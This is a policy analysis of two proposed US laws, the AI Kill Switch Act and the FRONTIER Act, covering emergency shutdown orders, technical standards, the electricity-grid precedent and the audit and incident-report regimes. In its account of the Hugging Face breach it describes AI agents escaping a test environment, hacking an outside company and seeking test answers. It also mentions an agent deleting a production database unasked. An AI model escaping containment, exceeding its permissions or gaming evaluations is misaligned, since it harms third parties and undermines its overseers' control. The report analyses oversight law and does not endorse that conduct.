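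The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions under which the secretary would have to withdraw it.

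The secretary could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for violating the act, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, but would have to hold a hearing first. If a company were willing to pay rather than comply, the secretary could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to force it to comply.

The sponsors' description differs from the bill's text. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as applying to a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the text, the secretary could act only after a covered incident had happened, not on a prediction of catastrophe. That incident could fall far short of a catastrophe, because three of the four kinds involve no minimum damage. Lieu also describes a graduated response, with restrictions first and a shutdown only as a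 last resort. The text requires a proportionate response but does not require restrictions to come before a shutdown. CISA would only have to consider a graduated framework when it wrote the rule on shutdown controls.

The emergency power does not depend on CISA's rules, so the secretary could apparently use it from the day the bill became law.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a model stopped based on what it might do. This describes the bill as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, before Trahan outlined a revision.

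The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Falling share prices do not count as property damage. The model must also play one of these parts:

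- it gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes lawful federal activity, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and dangers from information people could already find elsewhere.

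An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is loose because the adjectives describe the risk rather than the disaster. A model that could help somebody start an epidemic three years from now arguably poses a present risk. A court might reject that reading because it would give the word "imminent" almost no effect, but the drafters could rule it out by requiring that the disaster itself be likely to happen soon.

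Any company that has trained or started training a frontier model could receive an order, even if it falls below the revenue and spending levels at which the bill's audits apply. An order could suspend or restrict development, deployment or the company's internal use. It could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels of access, and the secretary could make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place.

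The process begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

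To keep the model stopped for longer, the secretary must issue a final order based on a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published test methods that bear on the question, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This is one way the slower work of writing standards would support the emergency power, although the secretary could also use the power before any methods existed. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding on the facts at that date.

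A developer can demand a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but a court might borrow the low standard from federal contracting rules, where the phrase means information sufficient to support a reasonable belief.

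Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the decision is due by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. The secretary therefore has five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order dated 15 April would run until 14 July, for a total stop of 135 days before any renewal. If the secretary misses 15 April, the developer may resume, and the secretary cannot issue another provisional order for the same activity without materially different facts.

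No court could review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except to hear certain constitutional claims. After that, only the federal district court in Washington could review the order, and the court could overturn or suspend it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The developer would have to obey the order while the case went on. Even without a lawsuit, the secretary would have to withdraw an order once the developer met the conditions written into it or the imminent risk had passed. A developer could apply for withdrawal and would be entitled to an answer within 14 days.

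Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A person who willfully disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The most unusual clause makes section 8 the only route. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) describes the section as the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text names the president among those actors, so a president could not use the emergency statutes for that purpose. Another directive like the one in June would be unenforceable if officials based it in substantial part on such a risk, and the developer could sue to stop it. An administration could still restrict a model for another reason, such as espionage, so the clause would probably lead to lawsuits over the government's real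 motive.

The same clause would interfere with the Kill Switch Act. It overrides any other law that authorizes such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could argue that the Department of Homeland Security had no authority to stop its model. The department would presumably answer that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk, or that Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act later and meant it to have effect. Congress could remove the conflict by adding one sentence to either bill.

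The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the commerce secretary's emergency authority unique. The Kill Switch Act grants a comparable power, but only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official stop training.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | Secretary of commerce |
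| Companies | At least $500 million in prior-year revenue from the technology, which others can use | Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model |
| Models | More than $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | None for three of the four kinds of incident | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
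| Events in structured testing | Excluded | No exclusion |
| Warning before the order | None required | Required unless the danger is too close |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First appeal | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 days |
| Court | Appeals court in Washington, petition within 60 days | District court in Washington, after a final order |
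| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison for willful violations |
| Company's incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

### Applying both bills to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that measured its models' skill at complex computer attacks by prompting them to attempt some. Its agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Lieu writes that they took tens of thousands of actions, exchanged messages about weaknesses they had found, and were looking for the answers to their test. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the agents used a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and Roll Call adds that one was unreleased. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous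 agent had attacked it, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agent was its own.

It is unclear whether the Kill Switch Act covers OpenAI, even though the company sells access to some of the world's most capable models. To be covered, a company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If the phrase means large AI systems in general, OpenAI is covered. If it means the particular model in the incident, the bill would miss every new model until at least the following year, because a model that went on sale in 2026 has no revenue from 2025 and an unreleased model has no revenue at all. The bill's sponsors surely did not intend that, and CISA could correct it when it updated the definitions.

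The models themselves probably qualify as covered systems, since $100 million of computing is a modest sum for a leading model, but OpenAI does not publish its training costs in enough detail to be sure. If "such technology" has the general meaning, the unreleased model would count too, because the definition does not require a system to be available outside the company.

The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast has asked whether the bill would cover a breach that began that way. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the testing ended when the agents left it. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still running and that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The government's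 reading better fits the exclusion's purpose, which is to let companies provoke bad behavior safely. But Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so it should not leave the point open. They could fix it by stating that the exclusion ends when a system acts on computers outside the test.

If the exclusion did not apply, the government would still have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. None of the accounts from July describes deaths or $100 million in losses. Loss of control requires an unintended goal, even if there is no damage, and Lieu himself has written that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". On that description, the model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, and only its method was unauthorized. The government would have a better argument under one of the bill's examples of lost control, in which a system alters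 safety restrictions without permission.

The FRONTIER Act would very likely cover both OpenAI and the models. OpenAI has almost certainly trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill covers internal use, so it would not matter that one of the models was unreleased. The bill has no general exemption for testing. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, because "loss of control" of a frontier model is a reportable incident even if no one is hurt.

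An order would be much harder to justify. The breach was a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, a kind of conduct the bill lists, but nothing in the July accounts suggests 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The secretary would have to find a material risk that the same models would cause a disaster of that size if OpenAI continued to use them. An official could argue that agents able to break into a large technology company might also get into a hospital or a power company. OpenAI would reply that it had contained the agents and was strengthening its protections. A provisional order on this evidence seems possible, but a final one would need proof of what the models could do to targets where a breach would be much more dangerous.

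The breach has already led to one attempt to change the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A duty to keep test systems contained would apply before an escape, when officials have no incident or imminent catastrophe to cite.

### False alarms and political misuse

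Stopping a widely used model by mistake would itself cause harm. Businesses, hospitals and government offices that relied on it could lose access within hours, and neither bill would compensate them or the developer.

The Kill Switch Act carries the greater danger of a false alarm because its definition of lost control is so broad. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April without asking first. If that agent ran on a covered model, the secretary could plausibly call the episode a loss of control and order a shutdown for every user. The bill's main protection is that the order must be proportionate, and in this case suspending one customer's account would surely be enough. CISA must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version, but only when it writes the rule on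 shutdown controls.

The FRONTIER Act has a higher threshold and more safeguards, including the warning, the chance to fix the problem, the written reasons and the automatic expiry. Its weak point is the first 45 days, when the secretary can act on a preliminary determination and the hearing officer may be someone the secretary chose. A developer with a strong case could lose more than six weeks, a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few months.

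The same features could help an official who wanted to punish a company for its politics or favor its competitor. Brivael Le Pogam's objection to Amodei's plan, that nobody would control the officials who hold this power, applies here too. Under the Kill Switch Act, a hostile secretary would have to cite an incident, but minor incidents are easy to find and the order would have no end date. The company could go to court immediately, and judges would probably ask whether the order was arbitrary.

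Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days but would publish only final ones, so a provisional order could be issued and end without the public learning of it. The constitutional exception may also be too narrow to protect a company from retaliation. It preserves claims that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company that accepted the law as constitutional but said the secretary was punishing it for its speech might have to wait for a final order before bringing that claim, although courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

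Two changes could fix some of these problems without slowing down the first order. The Kill Switch Act could include the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and its duty to withdraw an order once the danger has passed. The FRONTIER Act could let a judge review a provisional order after a week or two while the order stays in force.

Lieu compares his Kill Switch Act to the recall powers that federal agencies hold over food, toys and cars. The comparison supports a power to stop models, but it also supports stronger procedural protections than the bill contains. The Food and Drug Administration must give a company the chance to act voluntarily before ordering a food recall, and must offer a hearing within two days of the order. The Kill Switch Act provides no hearing on the order itself. Lieu also cites polling in which 86 percent of voters wanted companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but that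 result doesn't show that voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when companies use it.

### Models whose weights are already public

Both powers work best when a model runs on computers its developer controls, because no order can recall the copies of an open-weight model that other people already have.

Some open-weight developers might fall outside the Kill Switch Act. The act covers companies that provide access through a programming interface, a hosted service "or other similar mechanism", and a plain download may not qualify. A company that gives its model away may also earn too little from it to be covered. CISA must consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it could bring these developers in, but it could not give them a way to shut down copies that other people have downloaded. In August, Lieu called for quick passage and pointed to unauthorized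 hacks by advanced closed-weight models, the kind his bill handles best (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act goes further: unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. It would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and was working alone, so for open-weight models, the order would have to come before release. The FRONTIER Act would allow that if the secretary could show an imminent catastrophic risk by then. The Kill Switch Act generally would not, because it requires an incident outside testing, and an unreleased model has few chances to cause one.

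### Whether an order could come in time

Before an official can order a model stopped, somebody has to notice the problem, tell the government, and persuade the official that the legal test is met. The company then has to comply. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. Under both bills, the company's reporting period starts only when it learns of the incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so even the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours could begin after an attack was over. That bill would also let members of the public report incidents in confidence, so a victim like Hugging Face could report directly to the Commerce Department.

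For attacks that take hours or days, a company's ability to shut down its own system is likely to matter more than the secretary's power to order a shutdown. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can do this. The Kill Switch Act would require them to be able to. But a company can stop only what runs on its own machines, so it could not shut down a copy if the system had copied its weights to someone else's servers. The act counts a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, which might allow an order before any copying took place.

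The FRONTIER Act suits slower dangers. If an outside assessor found before release that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, officials might have weeks to act. An independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. But these organizations will not exist until the government licenses them, so for the Act's first year or more the secretary would depend on company reports, tips and the government's own testing.

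Either secretary would also need staff who could judge a technical claim within hours. Commerce already has CAISI's model testers, although the bill does not require the secretary to consult them. CISA's capacity is less certain. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, urged Congress to make sure the agency had enough people, technology and money for its existing cyber-defense work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Kill Switch Act would add rulemaking, investigations and forensic checks to that work but authorizes no new funds.

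Gottheimer would prefer to examine models before they reach the public. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This review could keep a dangerous model from the public without anyone having to prove an emergency. But it would come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

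## What a technical standard is and how it becomes law

Officials deciding whether to stop a dangerous model and developers deciding whether to release a new one need a test that both can look up in advance. A technical standard, meaning a written specification or test method, can supply one. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* defines technical standards as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices". The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-119* (2016), a White House instruction to federal agencies, also includes definitions of terms and test methods but excludes codes of ethics.

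Guidelines and benchmarks resemble technical standards. A guideline offers advice but doesn't define what counts as passing or failing. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is a guideline, and an organization can adopt as much of it as it likes. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, but somebody still has to decide what score means a model is too dangerous. A benchmark can become part of a standard once a standards body specifies how to run it and what result is acceptable.

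An agency rule is law, and a company that breaks it can face penalties. A standard is voluntary until a law, contract or court gives it legal force. A company's own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may contain detailed tests and thresholds, but the company writes the policy, judges its own compliance and can amend it at any time.

### Standards for outcomes, design and management

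An outcome standard, which the circular calls a performance standard, requires a result but leaves the method open. For example, it might require a model to refuse 99 percent of a fixed set of requests for help with making nerve agents. A design standard prescribes the method, for example by requiring a developer to encrypt its model's weights and have two employees approve every copy.

A management standard covers how an organization runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and audit its own work. A company could be certified under it and still release a dangerous model, because the certifier examines the company's procedures, not what the model can do.

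The Office of Management and Budget says agencies should prefer outcome standards where feasible, because these give companies the most freedom in how they reach the result. That preference makes sense only if the test measures the real danger. A model could pass the nerve-agent test and still give the same help to someone who worded the request differently. Where no reliable test exists, regulators may have to rely on design and management standards.

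### Who writes standards

NIST wrote the encryption standards that federal agencies use, but private organizations such as ASTM International and the engineering association IEEE write most American standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits such organizations and represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO writes AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission and usually takes about three years to produce a standard.

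Under the circular, a private body's work counts as a consensus standard only if the body

- lets interested parties take part without discrimination;
- involves a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating;
- gives people time to review drafts and resolves their objections fairly;
- hears appeals about its procedures;
- reaches general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

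A single company therefore can't veto a standard. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but any standard they wrote alone would probably fail the balance requirement.

### What the 1995 Act and Circular A-119 require

President Clinton signed the 1995 Act on 7 March 1996, according to the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. The Act requires agencies to use consensus standards when they carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult the bodies that write these standards, and help develop them when that serves the public interest and fits the agencies' missions and budgets. An agency can use a different standard if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but the agency's head must explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget.

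That exception is wide because the circular's definition of "impractical" covers a standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another. An agency can also write its own standard when no suitable one exists, but it should hold back if a consensus body is likely to publish one in time. The agency still decides how much risk is acceptable, so neither document would force the Commerce Department to accept a weak AI standard or wait indefinitely for a better one. Both documents are directed at agencies, so Congress can still name a different author or set a deadline in an AI statute.

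A World Trade Organization agreement also requires the United States to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement excludes services, so it may not apply to a model that customers access only over the internet.

### Five ways a standard acquires legal force

To incorporate a standard by reference, an agency names a particular edition in a rule, normally after public comment. Companies must then follow that edition as if the agency had printed it in full. A newer edition is not binding until the agency adopts it. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to review such references every three to five years. Many standards are under copyright, so companies and the public may have to pay to read part of the law. Agencies are supposed to work with the publishers to make the text more available,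 for example through free read-only copies.

Congress can instead let a private body write standards that become binding when an agency approves them. Electricity works this way.

A safe harbor protects companies that follow a named standard but doesn't require anyone to follow it. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a defense if people sue it over a data breach. When NIST revises the framework, businesses have a year to meet the new version, so NIST can change what a business must do to keep the defense without a vote by Ohio's legislature. A presumption of compliance gives weaker protection, because a regulator can still try to prove that a company following the standard broke the law.

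The government can also put a standard into its contracts. Defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information, for example, must follow NIST's security requirements. A company can avoid such requirements by not selling to the government, but that may be expensive for a large AI developer.

Finally, courts can use standards as evidence of reasonable care. Someone harmed by an AI system could point to a standard the developer had ignored. A company that follows common practice can still lose. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs lacked them too.

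| Route | Who can change the rule | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | The agency, by naming a new edition | Months if nobody objects, often more than a year otherwise |
| Agency approval | The private body proposes and the agency approves | Often about two years |
| Safe harbor or presumption | The standards body, if the law follows its latest edition; otherwise the legislature or agency | On publication or after a grace period, if the law follows the latest edition |
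| Procurement | The agency that buys | The next contract; rules covering all contracts take longer |
| Evidence in court | Judges and juries, case by case | Years, and only after someone sues |

### Electricity, from the 2003 blackout to binding standards

American utilities relied on voluntary reliability standards for almost forty years. They founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) on 1 June 1968, after a blackout in November 1965 cut power to 30 million people. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) recounts that NERC's system depended on peer pressure. First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the system today.

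In 1997 an Energy Department task force and a panel set up by NERC both concluded that the standards had to become mandatory because competition between power companies was growing. NERC's board approved draft legislation on 1 February 1999. Members of Congress put the draft's language into several bills, none of which passed.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, and cost roughly $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly. Trees had touched power lines, and operators were poorly trained and lacked adequate alarms and other tools for monitoring the grid. In its final report, dated 5 April 2004, a US-Canadian task force named mandatory standards as the most important step for preventing another blackout.

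NERC started preparing before Congress acted. According to NERC's *Milestones*, it had turned its old policies and guides into 90 measurable standards by 12 November 2004. Its board adopted them on 8 February 2005, and they took effect on 1 April but were still voluntary.

The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005 and included NERC's draft language almost word for word. It told FERC to certify one organization to write and enforce standards. FERC can approve a standard that it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC cannot rewrite a standard, so it must send any it rejects back to the organization, but it can order the organization to write a standard on a particular problem.

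FERC issued its procedures on 3 February 2006, just inside the law's 180-day deadline. On 4 April NERC applied for certification and filed 102 standards. FERC certified NERC on 20 July, and by the end of August changes to the filing had raised the total to 107.

FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards on 16 March 2007, the date on its *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). (NERC's timeline gives 15 March.) The commission left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. It ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83 it approved.

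The 83 standards were due to take effect on 4 June 2007. FERC (2007) announced a later date after the Government Accountability Office determined that the Congressional Review Act required one. The Act delays major rules so that Congress can examine them. Compliance became mandatory on 18 June, and violators could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The process took three years and ten months from the blackout, and 22 of those months came after the law passed. It went that quickly because NERC already had decades of written practice and a draft bill that much of the industry supported. An AI law would probably start with less text that people already agreed on, so the step after passage seems likely to take longer than 22 months.

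FERC made 56 imperfect standards binding while NERC improved them. If it had waited for the improvements, most of the first set would have stayed voluntary for longer. A regulator could do the same with AI standards if the first versions were clear enough to enforce.

### Arguments for relying on standards bodies

Supporters argue that standards should come from people who understand the technology. Until 2005 FERC was mainly a regulator of energy markets, and grid engineers worked elsewhere. Similarly, much of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies. Congress told FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical judgment, though not to its views on how a standard would affect competition. FERC has read this to mean that NERC must still explain why a standard would work.

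Standards are also easier to update than statutes. Since 2007 FERC has ordered NERC to write standards on solar storms, physical attacks on the grid and supply-chain security, and none of them required Congress to pass a new law.

It also helps if companies agree on a standard before it is enforced. Companies that helped write a standard are more likely to understand it and may be less inclined to fight it in court. NERC reports that its members and other interested parties overwhelmingly supported the standards its board adopted in 2005.

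First and Faugust found that contact between trees and power lines had not caused a cascading blackout since the one in 2003, though they acknowledge that this may be luck. Large blackouts in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011 had other initial causes, but both times operators again could not see clearly what was happening on the grid.

### Industry control, delay and paperwork

Critics worry that companies will write weak rules for themselves, and the electricity industry offers some evidence for this. NERC's standards normally need two-thirds approval in a stakeholder ballot, and in one project voters blocked a change that FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC called this a misuse of the process and told NERC to change its procedures. Under a 2011 rule, NERC's board can lower the threshold to 60 percent after a technical conference, or order a new draft that complies. The board first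 used these powers in 2024, after a standard for equipment such as wind and solar plants had failed several ballots, and the standard passed after the conference.

FERC can set deadlines, and it warned early on that it would not accept a "lowest common denominator" standard that failed to protect the grid. But it can't write the standard itself if NERC keeps producing weak ones, which weakens the usual argument that a strong regulator can keep industry in check. Congress could avoid this problem in an AI law by letting the agency issue its own temporary standard when the private body fails.

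Delay has been the more serious problem. NERC said in 2007 that it could write most standards within 12 months and harder ones within 15. By 2010 standards were taking an average of 21.7 months, and NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the more than 330 changes FERC had ordered in 2007.

One delay may have led to deaths. After a cold spell disrupted power in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a standard for winter weather. It dropped the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather a low priority in 2013. In February 2021, a freeze in Texas and neighboring states led to the largest controlled power cuts in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards four months later. Dropping the project was perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps, according to First and Faugust. FERC shares the responsibility, since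 it could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011.

Interim standards can reduce the wait. In October 2006 the reliability body for the western grid asked for comments on eight standards under a fast procedure that required it to write permanent replacements later. FERC approved them eight months later, on 8 June 2007, according to its *Order Approving Regional Reliability Standards for the Western Interconnection* (2007). Commenters complained that the penalties did not match NERC's and that compliance would be hard to measure. The body could move fast because it was copying criteria that many western utilities already followed under contract. Where no such criteria exist, a law may need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act until the standards are ready.

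Mandatory standards can also produce paperwork that does little for safety. In 2013 FERC let NERC drop 34 requirements that were redundant or gave the grid little protection, including some about collecting information and keeping documents. After a second review, begun in 2017, FERC approved removing 70 more. Defenders can fairly say that the system corrected itself, although the first cut came six years after the standards became binding. Outcome standards would reduce such paperwork, because an inspector can test the product instead of reading files about it. For AI, this approach requires tests that a dangerous model would fail.

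## The federal bills built on standards and audits

The main House bill on AI safety would have the Commerce Department license several private assessors. Each assessor would use its own test methods, which the department would first have to approve. In the electricity model, by contrast, one private body writes standards and a federal regulator approves them. The bill's approach comes from a much larger draft that the sponsors published in June.

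### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June with two more members from each party. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered topics from school curricula to fraud, but its first part dealt with frontier models. The draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year, and let it collect fees from assessors and large developers. CAISI could also have paid scarce technical experts more than the usual federal scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

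CAISI would have written voluntary guidelines, best practices and standards on AI security. They would have covered tampering with models, attacks designed to make a model misbehave, and interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that CAISI's authorities would have ended three years after enactment. ISO usually takes about that long to produce one standard.

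The draft's compulsory duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by CAISI, to examine its safeguards twice a year. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation could have won reinstatement and double back pay.

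Saxena reports that the sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills by subject because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. By mid-November, the act had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte suggested in September that the sponsors could recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

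Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the IVOs, so CAISI would need another bill to give it a legal basis. The sponsors' summary mentions no money for the new office. Large developers would pay a registration fee that covers only the cost of registering them.

### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts companies by size, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

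| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A safety framework, an annual audit, registration, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
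| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The revenue and spending totals cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and change on the first day of each month. The operation count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning.

A hypothetical company, Larkspur AI, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has had $900 million in revenue, $600 million of it last year, and spent $4 billion developing AI. Larkspur is a large frontier developer and would need an auditor but not an IVO, whereas the June draft would have required an IVO because last year's revenue exceeded $500 million. Even if Larkspur's spending rose to $15 billion, it would not need an IVO until its revenue also passed $5 billion.

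Because the tiers require both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the start-up Safe Superintelligence was worth about $32 billion and had about 320 words on its website. If a similar company trained a frontier model but never released it and earned less than $50 million, it would have to report incidents but would not have to publish anything. Anthropic avoided this gap in a draft bill it shared privately with members of Congress. The framework behind that draft covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget over $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

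The under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by rule but could not lower them. Yet she would have to consider efficiency gains, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing and are therefore a reason to lower the 10^26 threshold. If a dangerous model fell below that threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### The safety framework and its audit

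A large developer's "frontier AI framework" is a public document that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, how the company

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests its models against them;
- decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- has third parties assess the risk and the safeguards;
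- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- draws on widely accepted national, international and industry practices.

The company chooses the thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the under secretary sets by rule. It must then follow its own framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would give legal force to documents like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

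A company could still rewrite its framework. The House bill gives it 30 days after a material change to publish a justification, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model that the old framework would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later. Only the under secretary's minimum requirements would limit what it could change.

Every year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted records and access to staff and systems, although the developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on site without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Auditors need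 relevant expertise but no license. The bill does not require them to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company could pass every year by meeting its own lax thresholds.

### Incident reports

All three tiers must report critical safety incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The reportable incidents are

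- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The bill does not define loss of control. One developer might report every agent that exceeds its instructions, while another might report only agents that escape onto the internet, so their numbers would be hard to compare.

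Three of the four kinds of incident do not require any harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so the government would learn about near misses. It could still stop a model only if there were a danger of a much larger disaster, but the reports would be useful for writing standards, since engineers can learn from failures that hurt nobody. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, defended the bill on similar grounds after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July. She said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The public would not see the full reports, which are confidential, but the under secretary would give Congress anonymized totals once a year. State attorneys general could request the reports themselves and sue developers that broke the rules.

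### Licensed assessors and the test of "acceptable levels"

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. An applicant for an IVO license would have to submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with new technology. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise her.

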